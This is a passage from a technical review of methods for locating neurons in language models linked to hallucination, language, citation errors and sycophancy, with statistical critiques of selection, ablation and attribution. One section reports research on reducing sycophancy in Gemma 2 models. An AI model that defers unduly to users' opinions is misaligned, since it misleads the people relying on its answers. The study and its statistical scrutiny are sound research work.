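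Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. If so, "hallucination neuron" is too narrow a name. However, one of the four tests, the benchmark with misleading text, is ambiguous. It counts an answer as correct if it follows the text, so a higher score could also mean that the model is better at using the information it was given.

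The classifiers also worked on the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so whatever they detect probably arises during pretraining.

### Five checks on the selection

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. For Gemma, the L1-penalized classifier trained on TriviaQA selected nine neurons and reached an AUROC of 0.811. Separate classifiers reached 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, a set of open-domain web questions.

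Cavus and colleagues report better results than the original study on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare the AUROC's distance from 0.5 with Gao and colleagues' gain in accuracy over random neurons. Accuracy on balanced classes is a fairer comparison, and by that measure detection clearly replicated at about the same level. With classifiers trained on TriviaQA in both studies, accuracy for Gemma 3 4B was 71.2% on TriviaQA (76.9% in the original), 78.1% on BioASQ (71.0%), and 65.3% on NQ-Open (70.7%).

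They then ran five checks to see whether the selected neurons are the only ones that could play this role. The table shows the results of three of these checks for Gemma. The TriviaQA column comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
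| Average Jaccard overlap between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under L2 | 10% | 25% | 0% |

**Correlation with unselected neurons.** Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. L1 chooses arbitrarily between neurons that are this correlated. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variation, so they may still differ considerably. Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether the correlated unselected neurons predict hallucination equally well or have the same effect when suppressed.

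**Stability under resampling.** They repeated the selection on five bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the training examples. Jaccard overlap is the number of neurons two selections share, divided by the number in at least one of them. For selections of equal size, the values of 0.45 to 0.69 mean that about 62% to 82% of the neurons are the same. These overlaps are far higher than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons, but below the minimum of 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues suggest. That threshold is strict for small selections, because changing one of four neurons lowers the overlap to 0.6.

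They also trained the classifier with an L2 penalty and compared its highest-weighted neurons with those selected using L1. The two sets shared at most a quarter of their neurons. We would expect this if the L1 neurons belong to large correlated groups, because L2 divides a group's weight among its members, so each one ranks low. The low overlap is evidence of redundancy and doesn't mean that the L1 neurons are uninformative.

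Suppressing Gemma's nine TriviaQA neurons lowered the share of correct answers from 0.496 to 0.472, a small but statistically significant drop. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers as a control lowered it to 0.482, so suppressing the selected neurons reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point more. The significance test compared suppression with the unmodified model, not with the control.

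The direction of the effect also conflicts with the original claim, because suppressing neurons that promote hallucination should make answers more accurate, and here it made them less accurate. Doubling the neurons' activations lowered accuracy slightly too, to 0.490. The conflict may arise because Cavus and colleagues kept all neurons with non-zero weights, including any whose activity predicts correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights.

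Gemma's selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet a classifier trained on any of the three datasets predicted hallucination on the other two better than chance, so different neurons can evidently carry much the same signal. Three of Gemma's TriviaQA neurons also appeared in MedGemma's selection for BioASQ. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also in Gemma's BioASQ selection, and would be a natural candidate for a single-neuron ablation, which Cavus and colleagues didn't carry out.

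### What is left of the original claim

A handful of neurons can predict whether a model's answer to a factual question is hallucinated much better than random neurons can. But the results don't support the stronger claim that hallucination is located in those particular neurons, since a different sample or penalty would yield a partly different list that might predict about as well.

The re-examination used only five resamples, which give a rough estimate of stability, and tested only two small, closely related models. Cavus and colleagues also changed the labelling by matching answers with a mechanical rule and counting refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model always declined to answer could count as hallucinated. Their classifiers may therefore partly detect refusals, which Gao and colleagues had excluded. Cavus and colleagues also didn't check whether suppression damaged the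 model's general abilities. Such damage could explain the lower accuracy.

Prediction seems to get much worse on more distant tasks. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar classifiers on five models and six kinds of task, including legal questions, financial sentiment and finding flaws in code. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and only 0.563 on the others. But they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even a wrong choice between two options. A classifier for such a task might learn to recognise which option the model chose, which wouldn't help on other tasks. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, which wasn't significant. This result doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues' scaling results, which concerned compliance, not accuracy.

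### A more stable selection for fake citations

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5 32B that predict errors in the academic references it writes. They selected neurons separately for titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (the identifiers of online documents). To avoid the instability of L1, they used an elastic net, repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons selected more than 60% of the time. This left between 30 and 224 neurons per field, out of 1.77 million. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met the 60% threshold.

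The causal evidence is less convincing than the selection procedure. Suppressing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Suppressing the year and venue neurons made those fields less accurate. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain for titles is six or seven references. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four cut correct titles to 4.7%, but it also cut correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs from 54.6% to 2.4%. This looks more like general damage than an effect specific to titles.

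### Training selected units to reduce sycophancy

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a trained classifier to choose which parts of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to retrain. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, or undue deference to the user's opinions. They trained a linear classifier on sparse autoencoder features, then translated its weights back into the coordinates that the feed-forward layers read and write. They selected about 3% of these coordinates and trained only the weights connected to them. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, although they aren't hidden units.

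The results were mixed. The table shows how often the models chose a sycophantic answer over a neutral one.

| Questions about | 2B: before | 2B: after | 9B: before | 9B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

Sycophancy fell on two sets of questions and rose on political ones. The smaller model scored about 50%, the same as choosing randomly between two answers, so training may have removed its preference without teaching it to resist the user's view. O'Brien and colleagues compared their method with other ways of reducing sycophancy, but not with training the same number of randomly chosen coordinates. The improvements could therefore come from the training examples rather than the choice of coordinates.

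## Selecting neurons by their contribution to the output

Since a neuron can predict a label without having much effect on what the model writes, some researchers score neurons by how much they contribute to the output. This takes more computation than counting activations, and the scores need as much care to interpret.

### Selective neurons with little effect

The three invented neurons below have a gate activation of 2.0 on most French tokens and stay below zero on other languages, so LAPE can't distinguish them.

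| Neuron | Gate activation | Second branch | Length of w_out | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| P | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Q | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

Neuron P adds little to the residual stream because its writing vector is short, and neuron Q adds little because its second branch is close to zero. Even neuron N may not matter to the output, because later layers may not use the direction it writes in, or other neurons may have the same effect.

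### Removing a neuron

The most direct measure of a neuron's contribution is the change in the output when the neuron is set to zero. In LLaMA-2 7B, that would take about 352,000 runs of the model for every text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, avoid this cost by measuring the change in the output of the neuron's own layer:

importance = length of (layer output without the neuron − layer output with it)

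For a feed-forward neuron, this is the length of its contribution. Gao and colleagues' CETT measure divides that length by the length of the layer's output. One run gives the length for every neuron. The measure ranks N far above P and Q but, like CETT, it doesn't show how the contribution affects the model's answer.

Zhao and colleagues kept the neurons whose importance exceeded a threshold on every text in a language. They also counted rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model, disabling about 0.13% of neurons cut the average score for summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.4. Disabling randomly chosen neurons left the score at 26.7.

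The effect is large, but the rule doesn't require a neuron to be less important for other languages, so some of the damage may come from neurons that every language needs. Zhao and colleagues argue from further experiments that the neurons a language shares with English are not general-purpose. Yet when they disabled language neurons in Vicuna's middle layers, reading comprehension fell by 15.9 points in English and 15.3 in other languages. They conclude that the model solves tasks in English in those layers, but the result would look the same if the neurons were general-purpose. Disabling language neurons in the early layers had a more language-specific effect, with scores falling by 0.5 points in English and 7.9 in other languages.

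Training the selected neurons of Mistral 7B on 400 documents per language raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili, while training random neurons didn't help. English scores rose by 3.5 points even though the training included no English text, which again suggests that the neurons are also used for English.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient is a slope: it gives the change in the output per unit of change in a neuron's activation, for very small changes. One backward pass, the calculation that models use in training, provides the gradients for all neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to estimate the effect of swapping one input for another:

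attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

A neuron scores high only if the output is sensitive to its activation and that activation differs between the inputs. To estimate the effect of removing a neuron, we set its alternative activation to zero.

The estimate fails if the slope changes along the way. Suppose that raising a neuron from 0 to 1 increases the probability of the right word from 0.2 to 0.9, and raising it further changes nothing. If its activation is 3, the slope there is zero, so its attribution is zero, although removing it would cost 0.7. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the slope over the whole path from zero:

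attribution = activation × average gradient between 0 and the activation

In the example, the average slope is 0.7/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct 0.7. If only one neuron is scaled, the exact result always equals the effect of setting that neuron to zero. The method saves time only when it scales many neurons together, and each score is then one neuron's share of their joint effect. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps and about nine prompts per fact, and scoring BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons took 13.3 seconds per fact.

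They also found that the neurons with the largest activations were active on almost any prompt, averaging 2.47 on prompts that express the fact and 2.24 on random prompts. The neurons chosen by attribution averaged 0.49 and −0.02. However, ranking by activation alone is a weak baseline, because it doesn't compare neurons' activity across labels as LAPE does.

Attribution also needs such a contrast. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, applied integrated gradients to the second branch of Llama-2 7B's neurons, using multiple-choice questions in six languages. Some high-scoring neurons promoted the option letters or common words, so they contributed to answers in any language. Chen, Dejl and Toni reduced the scores of neurons that recurred across questions, then excluded those that recurred most often. The table shows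 the effect of changing the selected neurons on the probability of the correct answer, divided by the effect on unrelated questions.

| Selection | Neurons boosted | Neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Largest activation | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Attribution alone | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Attribution, recurring neurons scored lower | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Attribution, common neurons also excluded | 41.2 | 36.0 |

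Most of the improvement comes from the comparison across questions. A neuron's contribution to a French answer doesn't make it specific to French.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with an output score, such as the model's score for the next word, and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, working backwards. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small amounts that constant terms absorb. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use these rules, among others:

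- **Weighted sum:** each input receives relevance in proportion to its part of the sum. If three inputs contribute 5, 2 and −1 to a sum with a relevance of 12, they receive 10, 4 and −2.
- **Activation function:** the relevance passes through unchanged.
- **Product:** each factor receives an equal share, so a gated neuron's two branches get half each.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers applied the rules only within attention. Achtibat and colleagues' version covers the whole model and takes about as much computation as one backward pass. They tested it by removing words from LLaMA-2 7B's input in order of relevance. On Wikipedia text, their version scored 10.9 for identifying the words that mattered, compared with 4.1 for integrated gradients and about zero for a random order.

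*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the product rule's results can depend arbitrarily on the order of multiplication. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any factor to zero removes the full 24. For BERT on film reviews, the correlation between a word's relevance and the effect of removing it was only 0.22. Treating the attention weights as constants raised it to 0.52. For integrated gradients, the correlation was −0.05.

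Both tests concern input words. The evidence for neurons is more encouraging. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a closely related method to find the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a singular or plural verb. With one backward pass, it did better than integrated gradients with ten. About 200 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's preference when the rest were held at their averages. For a grammatical task in Pythia 1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that the two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons. These tasks are narrow and give researchers two specific outputs to compare, but a language has no such pair.

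### How CRANE selects language neurons

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, applied relevance propagation to English, Chinese and Vietnamese in LLaMA-2 7B. They computed each feed-forward neuron's relevance on every token and combined the results into one value, R, per text. For each neuron and language, they then calculated the kurtosis of these values:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here μ is the mean of R over the texts in that language and σ is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close to the mean and a few lie far from it. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Le and Li normalised the scores within each layer and looked for neurons with high kurtosis on one language and low kurtosis on the others.

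If a neuron is necessary for a language, they expect its relevance to have a more concentrated or heavy-tailed distribution. But kurtosis does not depend on the size of the contribution, as the example of three invented neurons shows.

| Neuron | Relevance on 100 French texts | Mean | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 9 on half, 11 on the other half | 10 | 1 |
| S | 1 on one text, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 98 |
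| T | 0.001 on one text, 0 on the rest | 0.00001 | 98 |

On average, neuron R contributes a thousand times as much to French as S does, but R has the lowest score. S and T have the same score because kurtosis doesn't depend on scale. LAPE has the same weakness, but its activity filter removes neurons that hardly fire. CRANE has no such filter.

The example also shows how noisy kurtosis can be. With 100 texts, the highest possible score is 98, and a single unusual text is enough to produce it. Le and Li don't report how many texts they used. They use kurtosis only to find candidate neurons, and rely on ablation to show that those neurons matter.

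### LangSpec-F1 and the ablation results

Le and Li measure how specific the damage is by combining two ratios. D is the drop in a language's score after ablation, with any improvement counted as zero.

precision = D(target) / (D(target) + largest D among the other languages)

recall = D(target) / original score on the target

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Disabling the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 0.372 to 0.223, a drop of 0.149. The largest drop in any other language was 0.106, in English. Precision is therefore 0.149/(0.149 + 0.106) = 0.58, recall is 0.149/0.372 = 0.40, and LangSpec-F1 is 0.47. The table gives accuracy in percent.

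| Neurons set to zero | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
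| Random, for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

Disabling CRANE's English or Vietnamese neurons does much more damage than disabling random ones, so these neurons clearly matter to the model. It is less clear that they are specific to their languages. Disabling either set has almost the same effect on English and Chinese, and the effects differ only on Vietnamese, by about six points. Much of the damage therefore looks general, with a smaller part specific to Vietnamese. Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive. They also write that CRANE scores higher than the other methods in every setting, but its Chinese neurons scored lower than random ones.

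The questions in all three tests have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. LangSpec-F1 does not correct for this, although a model that has lost all its ability should fall to about 25%, not to zero. Measured by the share of above-chance accuracy lost, disabling the English neurons harmed English least, with a loss of about 53%, compared with 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese.

The tests also differ in content. MMLU and C-Eval mostly test academic knowledge, while Belebele tests reading comprehension, so the extra damage on Vietnamese could partly reflect the difference in task. Belebele exists in all three languages, so using it for each would have removed this problem.

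The best evidence for specificity comes from LLaMA-2 7B Chat, where Le and Li disabled the neurons they had found in the base model. Disabling the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. On open-ended questions, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10, the Vietnamese score fell from 7.0 to 4.9 and the Chinese score from 6.8 to 5.5, while the English score barely changed. Disabling the English neurons again hurt performance in Vietnamese more than in English.

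### LAPE's weak result

Disabling the neurons LAPE selected did less damage than disabling random ones, although Tang and colleagues found that disabling LAPE's neurons sharply raised perplexity in LLaMA-2 7B. The multiple-choice results are compatible with that rise in perplexity, as are Mondal and colleagues' XNLI results, because choosing an option doesn't require writing in the language. Disabling random neurons may do more harm because some of them are active on every text, and LAPE tends to avoid such neurons.

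The open-ended results are harder to reconcile. Disabling LAPE's Chinese neurons lowered the chat model's Chinese score only from 6.8 to 6.7, whereas Tang and colleagues saw a much larger fall in LLaMA-2 70B. The difference may be due to model size or to the number of neurons disabled. Le and Li disabled the same number of neurons with each method but don't say how many. They also didn't measure perplexity, which would have shown whether their LAPE selection reproduced the original effect.

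Activations can still identify neurons that matter, despite LAPE's weak result. The selector in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also uses only activations, and mean replacement of its neurons causes far more on-target damage than mean replacement of LAPE's.

### Contribution and activation compared on the same sentences

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, avoided the problem of unequal tests by using 44 sentences in both English and Chinese. They selected neurons on 32 of them and measured the damage to next-token prediction on the other 12. When they ranked neurons by gradient times activation, disabling the Chinese neurons hurt prediction significantly more in Chinese than in English in all 17 models, but disabling the English neurons hurt prediction significantly more in English than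 in Chinese in only five.

They then ranked neurons in nine of the models by the difference in activation between the languages. The effect was significant in seven models for Chinese and seven for English. Wu and colleagues say that the asymmetry flips, but with equal counts it seems to disappear. A researcher who used only the first ranking might conclude that English rarely has neurons of its own, while one who used the second would find them in most models. Each language had only 12 test sentences, so the result for any single model could change with a different sample.

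## Errors from small samples and from testing many neurons

With only 12 test sentences per language, chance can change the result of an ablation. Chance can also change which neurons a researcher selects, because a selector scores hundreds of thousands of neurons on a limited sample of text and keeps the most extreme ones. Some of these have extreme scores only because of which texts were in the sample.

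### Neurons that rarely fire

Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 10,000 in each of seven languages, so it isn't specific to any of them. A researcher measures its firing rates on 1,000 tokens per language. The probability that it never fires in a given language is 0.9999^1000, or 0.905, so the probability that it fires at least once is 0.095. Its LAPE score is zero if it fires in exactly one of the seven languages:

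P(zero entropy) = 7 × 0.095 × 0.905⁶ ≈ 0.37

About 37% of such neurons therefore get the lowest possible score, although their true score is the highest possible, ln 7 (about 1.95). Another half of the neurons never fire, so their score is undefined, and the remaining 14% or so fire in two or more languages.

With more firings, the score gets closer to the truth, but on average it stays too low. Suppose the neuron fires n times in total, with a true share q_k of its firings on label k and an observed share r_k. Because the entropy curve bends downwards, sampling errors in either direction lower the result on average. To second order,

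observed entropy ≈ true entropy + (terms that average to zero) − ½ Σ (r_k − q_k)² / q_k

For independent firings, the average of (r_k − q_k)² is q_k(1 − q_k)/n. Since the K shares add up to one, the bias becomes

average bias ≈ −½ Σ (1 − q_k)/n = −(K − 1)/(2n)

This approximation holds when n is large. The table applies it to the example neuron.

| Tokens per language | Expected firings in all seven languages | Share with zero entropy | Average bias |
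|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 37% | n too small for the formula |
| 10,000 | 7 | 1% | about −0.5 |
| 100,000 | 70 | almost none | −0.04 |
| 100 million | 70,000 | almost none | −0.00004 |

For exactly seven firings, the formula gives −0.43, while the exact value is −0.52.

The bias is larger for neurons that fire less, so it also changes the order in which LAPE ranks neurons. A neuron that has no language preference and fires only seven times scores 1.43 on average. A neuron that fires many thousands of times scores that low only if it fires about eight times as often in one language as in each of the other six.

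### Hundreds of thousands of comparisons

Neurons that fire often can also look specific by chance. Suppose a researcher has 20 polite and 20 rude prompts, and a neuron fires on any prompt with a probability of one half. The probability that it fires on at least 15 of the polite prompts is 0.0207, and the probability that it fires on at most 5 of the rude ones is the same. The probability of both is

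0.0207 × 0.0207 ≈ 0.00043

If the researcher had picked this neuron in advance, this result would be strong evidence that it responds to politeness. But in a model with 350,000 independent neurons, we would expect about 150 to pass this test by chance, and another 150 to pass the reverse test for rudeness. With 40 prompts per class and the same 75% and 25% cutoffs, the expected number of false politeness neurons falls from 150 to 0.4.

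Selectors that use the size of activations have the same problem. With 20 prompts per class, the best of 350,000 neurons unrelated to the concept would reach an AUROC of about 0.9 by chance.

Neurons in a real model aren't independent. Those with similar activations pass or fail together, which makes the number of false finds less predictable, though the expected number stays the same. One sample might produce twenty false finds and another a thousand. A large group of similar neurons on the final list may therefore be little better evidence than a single neuron.

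### Tokens from the same document

Tokens in the same document share a topic, a style and often an author, so they carry less information than the same number of independent tokens. How much less depends on ρ, the correlation between a neuron's firing on two tokens from the same document. If the documents have m tokens each, every token is correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the measured firing rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The N tokens in the sample are then worth

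effective number of tokens = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each and a correlation of 0.05, this gives 100,000 / 50.95, or about 2,000 independent tokens. A correlation of 0.05 is easy to overlook. If a neuron fires on half of all tokens and has fired on one token in a document, its probability of firing on another token in that document is 52.5% instead of 50%.

Adding more documents helps much more than using longer ones, because each document counts as at most 1/ρ independent tokens, which is 20 here. If the same 100,000 tokens came from 1,000 documents of 100 tokens each, they would count as about 16,800 independent tokens.

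Clustering matters most for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron responds to chess notation, which appears in one document in 500 in every language. It fires on 5% of the tokens in those documents and never elsewhere, so its overall firing rate is 0.0001 and its within-document correlation is 0.05. With 100 documents of 1,000 tokens in each of seven languages, there is a 38% chance that only one language's sample contains any chess documents. The neuron then scores zero entropy. It may have fired 50 times or more, which is plenty according to the bias formula, but those firings may all come from one document.

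### Sample sizes in use

Sample sizes vary widely across published studies. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language, while *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used 100,000 for both its own method and its LAPE baseline. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) ranked neurons by average precision on 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. A researcher studying cultural knowledge may have only 100 or 200 questions per culture.

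The table below estimates how much a neuron's measured firing rates for two labels can differ by chance when its true rate is 50% for both. The last column gives the gap that about one neuron in 350,000 would exceed by chance, roughly 4.5 standard errors. For tokens, the calculation uses documents of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.05. Each question or sentence counts as one independent observation.

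| Data per label | Independent observations | Largest gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 100 | 32 percentage points |
| 200 questions | 200 | 23 points |
| 1,000 sentences | 1,000 | 10 points |
| 100,000 tokens | about 2,000 | 7 points |
| 100 million tokens | about 2 million | 0.2 points |

With 100 questions per culture, a neuron that responds to neither culture could by chance fire on 66% of the questions about Egypt and 34% of those about Japan. Even the smaller samples may be adequate for languages, because many neurons' firing rates differ between languages by far more than 10 percentage points.

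The smaller sample probably doesn't explain LAPE's weaker results in the distribution-aware study. A neuron that passes the activity filter fires on about half of the tokens in at least one language, which gives at least 50,000 firings. Even if these are equivalent to only 1,000 independent firings because of clustering, the entropy bias is about 0.003.

Comparing whole distributions takes more data than comparing firing rates, because the tokens are spread over many bins. Even when two samples come from the same distribution, chance differences push their measured overlap below 1. If B bins are about equally full and each label has n independent tokens, the shortfall is roughly √(B / (πn)). With 400 bins, it is about 0.04 for 100,000 independent tokens per label but about 0.35 for 1,000. A small study could use fewer bins. With 50, the shortfall for 1,000 tokens would be about 0.13. The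 distribution-aware study found that 50 bins selected almost the same neurons as 400, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.996.

### A fixed percentage always finds neurons

Because LAPE always keeps the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons, the number it selects is not evidence that a model has language-specific neurons. In the distribution-aware study, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons in both Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, although Aya was trained specifically to be multilingual. It would still select 4,587 if the language labels were shuffled, as long as enough neurons passed the activity filter.

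Scores based on ranks have a similar weakness. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for units that respond to medical diagnoses in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The units were the coordinates of each layer's output, not hidden units. For each diagnosis, Knauer and Rodner ranked all the units by mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the label. The top-ranked unit gets the maximum score of 7.74 for every diagnosis, however weakly its activation is related to the label.

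They therefore also measured how much of a unit's total score came from a single diagnosis, and corrected for the number of unit-diagnosis pairs. They did this for four prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would need intensive care, and the best pair was statistically significant in only two. In one of the other two, the best pair had the maximum score of 7.74 but a corrected p-value of 1.00, so it was no evidence of a real association.

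### Inflated scores and circular analysis

A neuron's score combines its true response with sampling error. Selecting the highest scores favours neurons with large positive errors, so their scores tend to fall on new data, even if the neurons are specific to the concept.

The 150 false politeness neurons fire on about 77% of the original polite prompts and 23% of the original rude ones. A classifier that used their average would label all 40 prompts correctly. On new prompts, the neurons would fire half the time in both classes, and the classifier would do no better than guessing.

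Using the same data to select neurons and to show that they are selective is called circular analysis, or "double dipping". Kriegeskorte and colleagues described the problem in brain research in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). Choosing a threshold or the number of neurons because it gives the best result on the test data can also make an analysis circular, even though it doesn't look like selection.

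Ablating neurons on the same texts used to select them isn't entirely circular if the selector used only activations, because the ablation measures something new, the neurons' effect on the output. Reusing the texts is more of a problem for attribution-based selectors, which choose neurons because they seemed to affect the output on those texts.

### Activity filters and minimum counts

LAPE's activity filter removes rare neurons that get zero entropy by chance. Gurgurov and colleagues describe the thresholds as a way to eliminate "noisy or non-informative" neurons. But the filter also removes neurons that are rare but exclusive, and it keeps all the false politeness neurons because they fire on at least 75% of the polite prompts.

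The filter can also add errors when samples are small. Suppose a neuron fires on 48% of questions about each of seven cultures, the sample has 100 questions per culture, and the threshold is 0.515. The chance that the measured rate exceeds the threshold is 24% for any given culture and 86% for at least one of the seven. In about a third of samples, the rate exceeds the threshold for exactly one culture. If LAPE selected the neuron in such a sample, it would assign the neuron to that culture because of sampling error.

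Requiring a minimum number of firings is less drastic. If a neuron fires equally often in seven languages, the probability that all of its n firings are in the same language is 7 × (1/7)ⁿ. Among 458,752 such neurons with five firings each, about 190 would get zero entropy by chance. With eight firings each, the expected number falls to 0.6. Keeping the average entropy bias below 0.05 with seven labels requires about 60 firings per neuron.

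These thresholds assume that the firings are independent, so requiring firings in a minimum number of documents is safer. A researcher can also correct the bias by adding (K − 1)/(2n) to each score, where K is usually the number of labels on which the neuron was seen to fire. The correction is therefore zero for neurons seen to fire on only one label, where it is most needed.

### Shuffling the labels

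A permutation test shows what the procedure finds when the labels are unrelated to the activations. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels and reruns the selection, then compares the results with those for the real labels. The shuffled runs have to include every step that used the labels, such as choosing how many neurons to select.

Researchers should shuffle the labels between documents, not between tokens. All tokens in a document then still share a label, so the shuffled data have the same clustering as the real data. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens would spread the chess neuron's firings across all seven languages. The shuffled scores would then be close to the maximum, and the neuron's real score of zero would wrongly look significant.

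Brain researchers face a similar problem because brain activity and behaviour both change slowly. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) looked for brain cells in mice that respond to behaviours such as rearing or touching an object. They shifted the record of brain activity in time relative to the record of behaviour, moving the part that ran past the end to the start. This breaks the link between the two records but preserves the slow changes within each. They required a minimum strength of association as well as a low p-value. Using the shifted recordings, they estimated that only 2–3% of the associations they accepted were false.

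When many neurons are tested, even the lowest p-value possible with 1,000 shuffles, about 0.001, is too weak a threshold, because about 350 of 350,000 neurons unrelated to the concept would reach it by chance. One solution is to record the highest score across all neurons in each shuffle. A neuron is significant at the 5% level if its real score exceeds this maximum in at least 95% of shuffles. The chance of any false find is then at most 5%, and the method automatically accounts for correlations between neurons.

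Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) used this method in *ConceptTracer*, a second study of TabPFN. They applied each shuffle to all the diagnoses at once, which preserved the relationships between diagnoses, and excluded diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases. Less than 1% of the units were significant. Transport accidents had appeared in the best pair for three of the four tasks in the earlier study, but they weren't in any of the best pairs in the new one. The earlier result may have come partly from having little data on transport accidents, although the model version and the score had also changed.

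The shuffles in the new study treated hospital visits as interchangeable. But the full training data averaged almost two visits per patient, and visits by the same patient resemble each other, much as tokens in a document do. Knauer and colleagues used only a small part of these data for most tasks, so repeat visits may have been uncommon. Shuffling by patient would have accounted for any that remained.

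Researchers can also test whether a procedure finds structure in an untrained model. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for pairs of neurons in two separately trained models that were each other's closest match. Every neuron has a closest match, however poor, so this rule might have produced many pairs even without learned structure. In untrained networks it found very few pairs, and their number didn't grow systematically with model size as it did in trained networks. The growth also disappeared in trained networks when the researchers disrupted the alignment between the two models' inputs.

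With enough data, a neuron can pass a permutation test even if its association with a concept is very weak. Suppose a neuron fires on 50.0% of English tokens and 50.5% of French ones. With 100 million tokens per language, this gap is about ten standard errors, even after allowing for the clustering assumed earlier. The gap is almost certainly real, but few people would call the neuron French-specific. Selecting neurons therefore also requires a minimum strength of association, like the one Pospelov and colleagues used.

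### The false discovery rate

Requiring no false finds may be too strict for a list of several hundred neurons. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false finds on the list, depends on how many neurons really do distinguish polite prompts from rude ones. With 20 prompts per class, a neuron that truly fires on 75% of polite prompts and 25% of rude ones has a 38% chance of passing the earlier test.

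| Real politeness neurons in the model | Real neurons selected | False neurons selected | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 150 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 381 | 150 | 28% |

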